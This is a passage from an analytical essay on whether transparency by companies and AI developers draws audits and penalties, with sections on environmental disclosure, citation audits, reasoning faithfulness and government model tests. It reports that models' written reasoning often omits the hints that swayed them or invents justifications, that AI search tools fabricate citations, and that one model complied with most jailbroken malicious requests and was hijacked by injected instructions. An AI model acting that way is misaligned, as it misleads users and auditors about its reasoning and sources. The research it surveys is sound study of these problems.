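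International research also suggests that scrutiny improves the quality of what companies disclose. *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* (Marquis, Toffel and Zhou, 2016) examined 4,750 public companies based in 45 countries for selective disclosure, which means reporting minor environmental impacts and leaving out major ones. For example, a company with five kinds of pollution might appear open by reporting four of them while omitting the fifth, which causes 80 per cent of the damage. The most damaging companies were less likely to do this, particularly in countries where they were more exposed to scrutiny and to global norms. This is evidence against the response link, but it concerns only the balance of what companies reported, so a company that reported nothing about its impacts would not count as selective.

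Some companies hide achievements because they fear criticism. Carlos and Lewis (2018), in *Strategic Silence*, studied companies that had earned a place in an index of sustainable businesses but did not publicize it. They explain this silence as a way to avoid looking hypocritical, since advertising a certification invites people to compare it with the rest of the company's conduct. They warn that activists who monitor companies could discourage the practices they want to promote. This supports the response link more directly than Kim and Lyon's results do, but the companies were keeping quiet about a favourable label that anyone could still find in the index.

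More recently, some companies have gone quiet about their climate goals. The consultancy South Pole surveyed more than 1,200 executives in 2022, and nearly a quarter said they did not plan to publicize their net-zero emissions targets beyond the minimum required. The figure does not show why. They may have feared that people would check the target and accuse the company of missing it, or they may have feared a political backlash. The *Washington Post* reported in 2023 that the asset manager BlackRock had removed a statement of its commitment to net zero from a web page, and by then several Republican-led states had withdrawn public money from the company over its climate policies. Those states objected to the goal itself, so more accurate claims would not have satisfied them.

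Companies may also worry about how customers will react. Font and colleagues (2017) found that tourism businesses in England told customers about only 30 per cent of the steps they had taken to be more sustainable. They attribute this to the businesses' fear that customers would expect a less enjoyable stay.

A company's behaviour is some evidence of which fear matters most. A company that fears being checked can be expected to withhold data from everyone who might check it, and to become more open once independent auditors have confirmed its figures. A company under political pressure may remove a slogan from its website but keep sending detailed emissions data to investors, and an audit confirming its achievements would not ease that pressure.

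### Investors and raters

Kim and Lyon's explanation assumes that investors dislike environmental spending, and they cite some evidence for this. Jacobs and colleagues (2010) found that share prices fell by an average of 0.95 per cent when companies announced voluntary cuts in emissions, and by 0.26 per cent when they won environmental awards from non-governmental groups. Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn (2011) found a fall of about 1 per cent after companies announced voluntary cuts in greenhouse gases.

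These losses may be a reaction to the spending that a company says it plans, so they are not clear evidence of a disclosure penalty. If the share price would have fallen whenever investors learned of the spending, staying silent would only have delayed the loss.

Investors seem to react differently to information about emissions themselves. In *Firm-Value Effects of Carbon Emissions and Carbon Disclosures*, Matsumura, Prakash and Vera-Muñoz (2014) studied large American companies from 2006 to 2008. Some had voluntarily reported their emissions to the Carbon Disclosure Project, which collects such data for investors. Among these companies, each additional thousand tons of carbon was associated with a $212,000 lower market value. But the median value of companies that disclosed was about $2.3 billion higher than that of comparable companies that did not. The researchers conclude that markets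 penalize all companies for their emissions and further penalize those that do not disclose them.

This is what unravelling predicts, since investors appear to treat silence as bad news, and it is the opposite of a disclosure penalty. But the size of the gap is a reason for caution. The median company that disclosed emitted 1.07 million tons, which corresponds to about $227 million at $212,000 per thousand tons. The gap between companies that disclosed and those that didn't is ten times that, so the missing information alone could explain it only if the silent companies' emissions were about ten million tons higher. Some of the gap probably comes from other differences, such as better management at companies that disclose, even though the researchers matched companies on many characteristics.

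Many investors rely on agencies that rate companies on environmental, social and governance issues, and these agencies often disagree. Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi (2022), in *Why Is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of the Beholder?*, found that raters disagreed more about companies that disclosed more. Disagreement also grew after countries made disclosure compulsory. The effect was stronger for outcomes, such as emissions or accidents, than for policies.

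Suppose two raters know nothing about a company's safety record, so both give it the industry average score of 50. The company then reveals that its accidents have fallen from five a year to three, but the industry average is two. One rater raises its score to 65 for the improvement, while the other lowers it to 35 because the record is still worse than average. The company's average score is still 50, but critics now have a bad rating to quote. If both raters had instead given the company a low score for disclosing nothing, the disclosure would have raised its average score.

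Christensen and colleagues also found that companies with more disputed ratings had more volatile share prices and were less likely to raise outside financing. This could make disclosure costly even when raters are not hostile to openness. The link may not be causal, since companies that are hard to rate may also be hard for investors to value.

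## Which AI systems outside researchers choose to audit

Academics who audit AI systems choose their own targets, usually without the developer's consent, whereas environmental and financial regulators have legal authority over the firms they check. The academics' published papers show which systems they chose. If transparency attracts auditors, open systems should appear in these papers more often than their popularity, risk and cost of testing would explain.

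### Audits of online platforms

*Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) reviewed 62 academic audits of algorithms in commercial or public use. Of these, 30 targeted Google (48 per cent), 8 targeted Facebook (13 per cent), and Amazon and YouTube were the targets of 5 each (8 per cent each). Google keeps the workings of its search engine secret, but anyone can type in a query and record the results. Only 4 of the 62 audits examined code.

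A later review, *WEIRD Audits?* (Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak, 2024), found a similar concentration. It covered 176 audits published up to the end of 2024, all of platforms that the public can use directly. Some audits covered several platforms, so the shares below overlap.

| Platform | Audits | Share of the 176 |
|---|---|---|
| Google Search | 67 | 38% |
| YouTube | 31 | 18% |
| Bing | 16 | 9% |
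| Twitter | 14 | 8% |
| Facebook | 13 | 7% |
| DuckDuckGo | 10 | 6% |
| ChatGPT | 7 | 4% |
| TikTok | 5 | 3% |
| Instagram | 2 | 1% |
| LinkedIn | 2 | 1% |

Google Search appears in more audits than YouTube, Bing and Twitter combined. Its popularity can explain this, but its transparency cannot.

Popularity does not explain the whole list. DuckDuckGo, a much smaller search engine, appears in 10 audits, while Instagram and LinkedIn appear in only two each. DuckDuckGo's total may be high partly because researchers use it as a comparison for Google. Search engines are easy to audit because anyone can use them without an account, whereas social networks usually require one and show each user a different feed. Bandy also suggests that the legal risks of collecting data from social networks kept auditors away.

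The later review includes only one code audit, which examined news apps whose code was public. Urman and colleagues say such audits are rare because most platforms keep their code secret. Publishing code therefore made code audits possible, but most auditors worked without access to code.

Auditors also tend to study their own country and language. Of the 176 audits, 100 used data from the United States and 96 had an author at an American institution. Three quarters examined content in English, while only five audits included Chinese and none focused on Hindi. Researchers anywhere could have tested most of these platforms, so unequal access does not explain the pattern.

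Bandy included four audits of algorithms used in criminal justice, but Urman and colleagues left out any system that ordinary people cannot use, such as police facial recognition. Their figures therefore show how auditors choose among accessible systems, but not how many systems go unaudited because they are inaccessible. The figures also probably undercount audits of chatbots, because researchers often call these "evaluations" and Urman and colleagues searched for terms such as "algorithm audit".

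### Which language models researchers test

No published count seems to cover all bias, safety and security evaluations of language models and compare open-weight with closed ones. Surveys of model use in research provide partial evidence.

*Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) identified the models used in 74,029 papers on language processing. Of the papers published since 2023, 47.8 per cent used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and 53.6 per cent used an open-weight model, with some using both. OpenAI's models appeared in 95 per cent of the papers that used these closed models. The open-weight models were mostly small, and models with 7 or 8 billion parameters accounted for 44 per cent of mentions where the size was known. Small models are much cheaper to run than large ones.

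*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) examined 157,446 papers from many fields, published between January 2023 and June 2026. Among papers that used a single family of models, the share using OpenAI's GPT models fell from 80.9 per cent in 2023 to 44.2 per cent in 2026. In 2026, 44.0 per cent used an open-weight family.

Dunivin doubts that researchers chose these models for their openness. After adjustment for date and field, 37.1 per cent of the 2026 papers from Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight family, compared with 9.2 per cent of papers with no observed link to China. But the papers from Chinese institutions were slightly less likely to use other open-weight families (15.0 against 18.5 per cent). Researchers who wanted openness itself should have favoured both kinds. Price, performance and language may matter more, although the data cannot separate their effects.

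Neither survey is limited to audits, since many of these papers used a model as a tool. *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (2025) covers a narrower field and lists the models that researchers tested for their ability to hack. Each of the first six papers on the list tested a closed model, and four also tested an open-weight one.

### Evaluations of social impact

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to counting which systems outside researchers audit. It covers developers' own reports on 186 models, along with 248 later sources, mostly from third parties, on topics including bias, harmful content, privacy and environmental impact. It scores each report from 0 to 3 for how much detail it gives.

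Their results can be used to check whether outside researchers concentrated on more open developers. The table covers eight developers, but not OpenAI, Google or Meta.

| Developer | Weights | Detail of its own reports (0–3) | Third-party evaluations | Of these, on environmental costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Open | 0.33 | 216 | 18 |
| Anthropic | Closed | 0.51 | 184 | 0 |
| BigScience | Open | 0.86 | 76 | 7 |
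| DeepSeek | Open | 0.77 | 66 | 0 |
| Cohere | Mostly open | 1.00 | 52 | 3 |
| Baichuan | Open | 0.50 | 36 | 0 |
| Amazon | Closed | 0.57 | 13 | 0 |
| Ai2 | Open | 0.60 | 11 | 5 |

Among these eight developers, Alibaba published the least detailed reports about its own models and had the most outside evaluations. Ai2, a non-profit that publishes training data and code as well as weights, had the fewest. Reuel and colleagues think outside scrutiny mainly follows popularity, though they note that their search favoured well-known models. They also counted different versions of a model separately, which can raise the total for a developer that releases many sizes, as Alibaba does.

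Openness seems to matter more for some topics than for others. Anthropic's closed models had 101 evaluations for sensitive content, not far below Alibaba's 134, but none for environmental costs. Researchers can measure how much electricity an open-weight model uses on their own machines, but not a closed one. The open-weight models from DeepSeek and Baichuan had no environmental evaluations either, even though researchers could have run these tests.

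Developers could therefore avoid some scrutiny of their environmental costs by not disclosing them. Reuel and colleagues found that developers' own reporting on these costs had declined sharply since 2023. An employee of one for-profit developer told them that companies stay silent because they "don't want to make themselves look bad". This gives some support to the idea that developers disclose less to avoid criticism, but one employee's explanation does not show that developers who had disclosed earlier suffered for it.

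### Reasons that auditors give

Researchers often explain in their papers why they chose a model, and their reasons vary. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) reports an audit of ChatGPT and cites its more than one billion users as the reason for choosing it. The paper describes such audits as technically and financially difficult. By contrast, *Large Means Left* (2025), a study of political bias, used popular open models partly because they cost less to work with.

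Some researchers pick open models because others have already covered the closed ones. *TriEval* (2026) tested three open-weight models and one inexpensive closed model for bias, toxicity and truthfulness. It left out GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the grounds that an earlier evaluation had covered GPT models thoroughly. Cost mattered too, since Hugging Face ran the open models for free. Taken alone, the three-to-one split would suggest a preference for open systems, but it partly reflects the earlier evaluation of GPT models.

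For other researchers, the research question determines which systems they audit. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that many experiments cannot support valid conclusions without information that is currently available only for open-weight models. Closed developers avoid these experiments because nobody can carry them out properly on their models.

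Auditors can reduce uneven selection by choosing a balanced list of systems in advance. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of the mental health treatments that chatbots recommend, covered 41 models from eight developers and aimed to balance developers and capability levels. All eight developers sold access through an API, so the researchers did not need the models' weights.

Even so, evidence about closed models can be harder to preserve. Only five of those 41 models offered a dated version researchers could specify, and developers could change some of the others without notice. Among the papers Dong and colleagues examined that used closed models from the three big companies, 34.3 per cent relied on at least one version that its provider had since shut down. Nobody can repeat those tests through an official service. An open-weight model remains available to anyone who keeps a copy, so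 auditors can keep finding and confirming faults in it for years. This could lead to more recorded faults for open models even if auditors initially tested both kinds equally often.

### The face-analysis companies left out of the first audit

An audit can also affect the companies it leaves out. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested commercial products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, all of which classify people as male or female from a photograph. Megvii's product, Face++, misclassified 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men and 34.5 per cent of darker-skinned women.

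Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test on the same photographs in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos. All three original companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, which put Face++'s rate at no more than about 17 per cent. The rates for the same group were 31.37 per cent at Amazon and 22.50 per cent at Kairos.

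Amazon and Kairos avoided the criticism that followed the first audit, but their products still misclassified many darker-skinned women. Anyone who read only the 2018 results could have mistaken Amazon's lack of published faults for better software. The companies named in the first audit got worse publicity at the time but soon made large improvements.

This comparison does not prove that publicity caused the improvement. The three companies may already have been working on new versions, and nobody tested Amazon or Kairos on these photographs in the first round, so they may have been improving too. But later results suggest Amazon also improved after auditors named it. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) reports that Amazon's software was at least 96.7 per cent accurate for every group in the same set of photographs.

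*Saving Face* (2020) suggests that audits may encourage companies to fix only the tasks that outsiders test. It found that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest gaps between groups in gender classification, the task for which auditors had publicly criticized them. In the 2021 retest, which used a different collection of photographs, Amazon's accuracy for its worst-served group was 92.9 per cent, although differences between the collections could also explain that result.

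These companies' software was closed, so they did not become targets by publishing their code or weights. The auditors sent the software photographs and recorded its answers. A company that sold similar software only to the police would have been much harder to test. The named companies responded by releasing better versions rather than withdrawing their products from outside testing, which counts against the response link in this case.

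### Twitter before and after free data

Twitter gave researchers unusually generous access to its posts. According to *This Sample seems to be good enough!* (2022), Twitter's academic service let them run complex searches of posts going back to 2006. Researchers could collect a million posts a month for free. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* notes that they wrote thousands of papers using Twitter's data.

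But few of these papers audited Twitter's own algorithms. In 2021, while the data was still free, Bandy listed Twitter among the influential companies that auditors had neglected. Data on posts does not reveal which ones the algorithm shows to each user, so it is not enough for many audits. By the end of 2024, Twitter had appeared in 14 audits and the much larger Facebook in 13. Free data may have helped Twitter draw more attention than its size would suggest, but Twitter never became the main target of algorithm audits.

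In 2023, Twitter began charging $5,000 a month for the amount of data academics had been getting for free. A cheaper plan offered only 15,000 posts a month for $200. Twitter also threatened to sue researchers who did not delete the data they already had, according to *Social Media Bot Detection Research*.

The change affected at least one audit. *Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy* (2023) identified advertisements by a label that showed which application had sent each post. During the study, Twitter ended the researchers' free access and removed the label. A company can make an audit harder by withdrawing data, whether or not it intends to avoid scrutiny.

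Twitter's motives matter for the response link, but this history does not show that the company closed its data because of audits rather than to earn money from it. *Post-Post-API Age* (2025) describes how Reddit soon introduced similar restrictions. Facebook had already restricted its data in 2018, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica misused information about Facebook users. Facebook was reacting to a harm of openness, but that harm came from misuse of the data rather than from an audit.

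It is also too early to measure the full effect on the number of audits, because many papers published up to 2024 used data collected before the change. X has since published much of its recommendation code, which allowed Bekavac and Mayer to audit it. The company became less open with its data but more open with its code, which changed the questions auditors could ask.

In the European Union, researchers' access to data now depends less on whether a platform chooses to share it. The Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must give qualifying researchers access to publicly visible data, and since October 2025 vetted researchers have had a formal procedure for requesting internal data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers proper access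 to public data, so in this case a company was penalized for withholding information rather than for disclosing it.

These rules select platforms by size, so a large platform cannot avoid them by disclosing less. But they cover research into risks in the EU and do not restore the open-ended access that Twitter once offered. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* says that auditors still lack vetted access to the outputs of chatbot interfaces and have to collect answers themselves.

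### Separating popularity, cost and openness

Companies that release both closed and open-weight models allow a rough comparison of the two within the same developer. Among the 2026 papers in Dunivin's study that used several model families, 64.6 per cent used OpenAI's GPT models and 6.4 per cent used its open-weight family, GPT-OSS. For Google, 32.9 per cent used the closed Gemini family and 14.6 per cent used the open-weight Gemma. If researchers chose models mainly for their openness, the open-weight families should have been used more than the closed ones. However, the closed families are better known, and GPT-OSS appeared only in August 2025, so openness could still have a smaller effect.

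Whether researchers seem to neglect open models or prefer them also depends on the baseline. Of the 186 models in the sample collected by Reuel and colleagues, 131 (70 per cent) were open-weight. Researchers choosing from that sample at random would therefore pick an open model 70 per cent of the time, well above the 44 per cent that Dunivin found in papers with a single model family. If they chose models in proportion to their users, they would probably pick open ones much less often, because closed products such as ChatGPT have so many users.

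The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that auditors choose systems that are easy or inexpensive to test. They study search engines more than Instagram, small open-weight models more than large ones, and sometimes whichever models a host will run for free. A developer could therefore reduce scrutiny by raising prices or blocking automated queries, even if it published just as much about its system. A developer that publishes a great deal could also attract few auditors if hardly anyone uses its models, as Ai2's low count suggests.

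A direct test would begin with a list of AI models, not a list of audits, so that it included models nobody had audited. For each model, researchers would record:

- which materials the developer had made public, and when
- how many people used the model and how much harm it could do
- what a standard set of tests would cost, including staff time and hardware
- how many outside bias, safety and security evaluations appeared in the following year

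Researchers could compare open-weight and closed models with similar use, risk and cost. They would need to analyse tests that require weights separately from tests that require only prompts, because closed models cannot be included in the first group. Models whose weights became public some time after launch would be especially useful, since researchers could see whether audits increased once the weights were available. User numbers would be the hardest to obtain because, as Reuel and colleagues note, developers of closed models rarely publish them.

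## What auditors can check when citations, reasoning, weights or data are exposed

The faults auditors find in a system depend partly on what its developer exposes. Extra material can help them find faults that an opaque rival may also have, such as bias. It can also add a new kind of fault for them to record, such as misrepresented sources. Auditors can't find that fault in a chatbot that names no sources, however unreliable its answers are.

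### How citation audits work

An auditor checking a citation needs to know whether the source exists and whether it supports the sentence that cites it. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) automated this for AI search tools and for "deep research" agents, which read many web pages and write a long report. The software splits an answer into separate statements, notes which sources each one cites, and downloads the sources. Another AI model then judges whether each source supports each statement. Citation accuracy ranged from 40 to 80 per cent across the systems. The AI judge is a weak point because its verdicts correlated only moderately with those of human checkers (0.62).

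Suppose an answer makes five statements and gives one source for each of the first four. If only three of those sources support their statements, citation accuracy is 75 per cent. The fifth statement has no citation, so it does not affect the figure even if it is false. The developer could raise the score to 100 per cent by deleting the bad citation and keeping the statement it was attached to.

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, examined only whether cited links exist. If a link was dead and the Internet Archive had no copy of the page, they assumed the AI had invented the link. By this measure, ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invented between 3 and 13 per cent of their links. The archive is incomplete, so some of these pages may once have existed.

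These results also show why auditors should compare rates, not totals. OpenAI's deep research agent gave 4,121 links and invented 3.5 per cent of them, or about 144. The company's GPT-4o search model gave 387 links and invented 8.8 per cent, or about 34. The agent was more reliable per link, but an auditor who listed every invented link would have found about four times as many from it.

Because the links were visible, dead ones were also easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for checking their own links, the share of dead links in their answers fell below 1 per cent. For GPT-5.1 it fell from 16.0 to 0.6 per cent. In Lambin and Raizonville's model, explainability has the same benefit of making faults easier to fix.

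A citation's link may work even though the page doesn't support the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models as research agents. For the leading closed models, at least 94 per cent of links worked and at least 80 per cent led to a page on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39 to 77 per cent of the claims. Two of the models did worse when they were allowed more searches. GPT-5.4's share of supported claims fell from 79 per cent with two tool calls, such as searches, to 17 per cent with 150, but its links remained just as likely to work, so a user who only clicked on them would have missed the decline.

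### Two audits of news answers

In early 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight AI search tools by giving each one excerpts from 200 news articles and asking for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. All the excerpts were easy to trace with a Google search. According to the *Columbia Journalism Review*'s "AI Search Has a Citation Problem", the tools answered more than 60 per cent of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Error rates ranged from 37 per cent for Perplexity to 94 per cent for Grok 3, whose citations led to an error page in 154 of 200 cases. The researchers ran each query only once, so repeating the test could give somewhat different figures.

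The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more correct answers than the free versions but also more wrong ones, because they declined fewer questions. Microsoft's Copilot declined more questions than it answered. A ranking by wrong answers alone would therefore favour a tool that often declined to answer.

One part of the audit depended on disclosure. Websites can ask AI companies not to collect their pages, but they have to address the request to a named crawler, the program that collects them. The companies behind five of the tools had published their crawlers' names, so the researchers could check whether those tools respected such requests. Perplexity Pro identified nearly a third of 90 excerpts from articles its crawler was not supposed to read. It may have found some of the text elsewhere, but the result was still embarrassing for a company that said it respected publishers' wishes.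 The researchers could not run this check on DeepSeek or the two versions of Grok because their crawlers' names were not public.

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran a larger audit later that year. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 271 journalists in 18 countries reviewed 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, without knowing which assistant had written them. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31 per cent of answers.

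| Assistant | Significant sourcing problems | Significant factual inaccuracies, apart from quotations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% | 14% |
| ChatGPT | 24% | 20% |
| Copilot | 15% | 18% |
| Perplexity | 15% | 16% |

Gemini had by far the worst sourcing but the fewest factual inaccuracies. When misquotations are included, all four assistants had accuracy problems in 18 to 22 per cent of answers. The journalists knew the news stories well enough to judge many facts without a source. Ordinary users usually can't, so an answer without sources is much harder for them to check.

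The audit's organisers considered including Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, but left them out because they often did not appear for questions about current news.

The BBC had run a smaller version of the test in December 2024 and published critical results in February 2025. In that round, 25 of 362 answers gave no direct link to a source, and most of these came from Gemini. In the BBC's part of the second round, 1 of 237 answers lacked a direct link. The assistants gave sources more often after the criticism, which counts against the response link. This evidence is limited because the questions and some of the product versions had changed, and sources were still often missing in other languages.

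Published results can also outlast the products they describe. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 45 per cent figure, although it was based on answers from May and June 2025.

### Scoring an answer without sources

Whether citation audits penalize openness depends largely on how they score answers that cite nothing. The EBU counted a lack of direct sources as a significant problem. Gemini gave none in 42 per cent of its answers, or about 284 of 675, and these account for more than half of its 483 answers with sourcing problems. Other scoring rules would have changed its result considerably:

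- If missing sources count as a problem, the rate is 483 / 675, or 72 per cent.
- If the audit drops answers without sources, the rate is 199 / 391, or 51 per cent.
- If those answers stay in the total but count as free of problems, the rate is 199 / 675, or 29 per cent.

Gemini would still have had the worst sourcing under any of these rules, but under the last one it would have been close to ChatGPT.

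Other researchers treat uncited claims differently. The scoring instructions for *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, give a claim zero for coverage if it needs a citation and has none. The instructions for *CompareDR* (2026), which compares research reports, label such a claim "not cited" and use a separate label for claims that the cited source contradicts.

| How the audit treats missing sources | Where | Effect on a system that cites nothing |
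|---|---|---|
| As a failure | EBU; *DEEPRUBRIC* | It scores badly |
| As a separate category | *CompareDR* | Its silence is visible but does not count as an error |
| In a separate success rate | Onweller and colleagues | It looks bad only to readers who check both figures |
| By leaving the system out | Rao and colleagues | It has no published error rate |

The results from Onweller and colleagues show why readers need to know both how often a model gives valid citations and how often the cited sources support its claims. Pixtral Large, an open-weight model, produced a report with valid citations for only 17 per cent of queries, while GPT-5.4 did so for every query. Where the models did give citations, the sources supported 51 per cent of Pixtral's claims and 48 per cent of GPT-5.4's. If every report without valid citations counted as zero, Pixtral's support score would drop to roughly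 9 per cent and GPT-5.4's would not change.

Rao and colleagues began with answers from 23 systems and excluded 13. Two of these were research agents from Anthropic and Moonshot AI. The data contained only one link for Anthropic's agent, and scores but no text for Moonshot's. Whoever collected the answers may have caused these gaps, but the effect is the same as if the developers had hidden the missing material. Three other excluded systems appeared to have invented all their links, which suggested that they had not searched the web. The exclusions therefore removed some of the worst apparent results as well as some of the systems with the least material to check.

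Missing citations are also more common in some languages. Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Truth*, put mental health questions to three free products and collected 1,140 answers. ChatGPT gave no citations in 14.5 per cent of its answers, Google's AI Overviews in 7.1 per cent and Perplexity in 0.3 per cent. For questions in Twi, a language spoken in Ghana, ChatGPT gave none a third of the time. Nguyen and colleagues counted the kinds of source the products cited. Answers without citations add nothing to such a count, so this kind of audit has the least evidence about the users the product serves worst.

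### Whether written reasoning shows what drove an answer

Auditors can use a model's written reasoning to learn why it gave an answer only if the reasoning mentions what influenced that answer.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so a faithful account of its reasoning would mention the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent.

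The figures vary greatly with the test. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that R1 described the influence of one such hint 59 per cent of the time, against 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model not specially trained to reason. The second model's written reasoning was just as visible but much less informative.

These tests require the model's full reasoning, but OpenAI showed users of its o1 model only a summary. If the summary does not mention the hint, an outsider cannot tell whether the model left it out or the summary did. Outside researchers therefore could not get a comparable result for o1, while Anthropic published a poor result for its own model and for DeepSeek's.

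When a model's reasoning is hidden, an auditor with black-box access can still see whether a hint changes its answer, and so whether the model is easily swayed. Some tests of written reasoning also work on models that explain themselves in the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Models sometimes gave the same answer to both and invented a justification each time. In this test, the models that exposed long reasoning did so less often. The rate was 13 per cent of pairs for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, 0.37 per cent for R1 and 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its longer form of reasoning switched on.

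In May 2025, soon after the critical studies, Google replaced the full reasoning of its Gemini models with summaries, and Anthropic began summarising long reasoning in its Claude 4 models. The timing is weak evidence that the developers were responding to the studies, because competition is a simpler explanation. Competitors can use a model's written reasoning to train their own models, and OpenAI had already given competitive advantage as one reason for hiding o1's reasoning.

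### Government tests of downloadable models

A government can test an open-weight model without asking the developer. *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, published in 2025 by the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. CAISI reported that when testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task.

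CAISI later evaluated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. It called the model the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, though behind the leading American models, and found heavy censorship in its answers in Chinese but little in those in English.

These evaluations do not show that open weights attracted the government's attention. Nationality is the more obvious reason, since the administration's AI plan had directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models. One of the American models, gpt-oss, was also open-weight. Most of the tests required only sending requests and reading the replies, so CAISI could run them on closed models too.

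Open weights can still affect the comparison. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can add filters that block dangerous requests or answers, but someone who downloads a model does not get those filters. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an auditor with black-box access cannot study a model separately from its filters. The comparison can therefore be between an open model without filters and a closed model with them. It still shows something about the risk to people who run the downloaded version, but less about which developer trained its model more carefully.

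OpenAI and DeepSeek also had different experiences of being tested. In 2025 OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer. CAISI found two security flaws, which OpenAI fixed within one business day and later described in a company post. Inviting the audit gave OpenAI time to make these repairs before the public heard of the flaws. DeepSeek had not invited its audit, and its faults appeared in a government report that presented its models as a risk to American users. The contrast fits the consequence link, but rivalry between the United States and China could explain much of it.

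### Who gains from scrutiny of open models

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning American policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* pointed out that companies with closed models stand to benefit when open models face more scrutiny. Critics, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, said the warnings could lead to regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors.

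Open developers would face a disclosure penalty in the full sense if closed competitors gained customers or lighter rules because open models are easier to test. Axios reported this incentive but no measured loss of sales. OpenAI also has an open-weight model that stricter rules could affect.

Downloadable models carry risks of their own. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer withdraw access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse. A company that finds a dangerous fault in a closed model can change the version everyone uses, but copies of an open-weight model with the same fault will remain in use whatever the developer does. The same fault can therefore justify different amounts of scrutiny in the two kinds of model.

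This reply supports closer testing of open models before release, but not lighter testing of closed ones. A fault in a closed product with hundreds of millions of users can do more harm than the same fault in an open model that few people download. Restricting open models would also leave outsiders with fewer systems to examine closely. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese open models would be a "big problem for doing research", because researchers can study and modify them more freely than closed ones.

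### A public dataset and its illegal images

The clearest case of a fault that outsiders could find only in an open project is in LAION-5B, a dataset published by the German non-profit LAION. It listed links and captions for 5.85 billion web images, and developers used parts of it to train early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion.

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that the LAION-5B dataset contained 3,226 entries suspected of linking to child sexual abuse material. Child-protection organisations and other outside specialists confirmed 1,008 of them. The true number was probably higher, since many links had stopped working before the search.

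About one in every 1.8 million entries was a suspected one. A random sample of a million entries would more likely than not have contained none, so a developer that showed auditors only such a sample could easily have appeared to have a clean dataset. Thiel could find the suspected entries because the whole list was public.

LAION withdrew the dataset that month. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links with the help of child-protection organisations. The repair was incomplete because people still had copies of the original and developers had already trained models on it.

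Outsiders could not search the training data of closed image generators such as Midjourney or OpenAI's DALL-E 3 in the same way, because the companies had not published it. Those datasets may have been cleaner or may have contained the same images, and the lack of a similar finding is not evidence either way. LAION's bad publicity therefore fits the detection link well, because outsiders could look for and document faults only in the open project's data.

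It is less clear that LAION suffered for openness alone. Publishing links to illegal images can help people find them, a harm that a private dataset does not cause. As with open weights, making the material public created part of the risk and also made that risk possible to discover.

The case is also mixed evidence on whether developers respond to audits by disclosing less. LAION withdrew the dataset for about eight months, which interrupted research that depended on it, but then published again. Other developers may have concluded that keeping their data private was safer. To show that, researchers would need evidence that some developers had planned to publish a dataset and changed their minds because of what happened to LAION.

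### How much deeper access adds

Casper and colleagues set out which kinds of check each level of access allows:

| Access | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Standard tests and searches for harmful answers |
| Grey-box (some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible words) | More efficient searches for failures |
| White-box (the full model) | Study of its internal workings, and further training to reveal hidden abilities |
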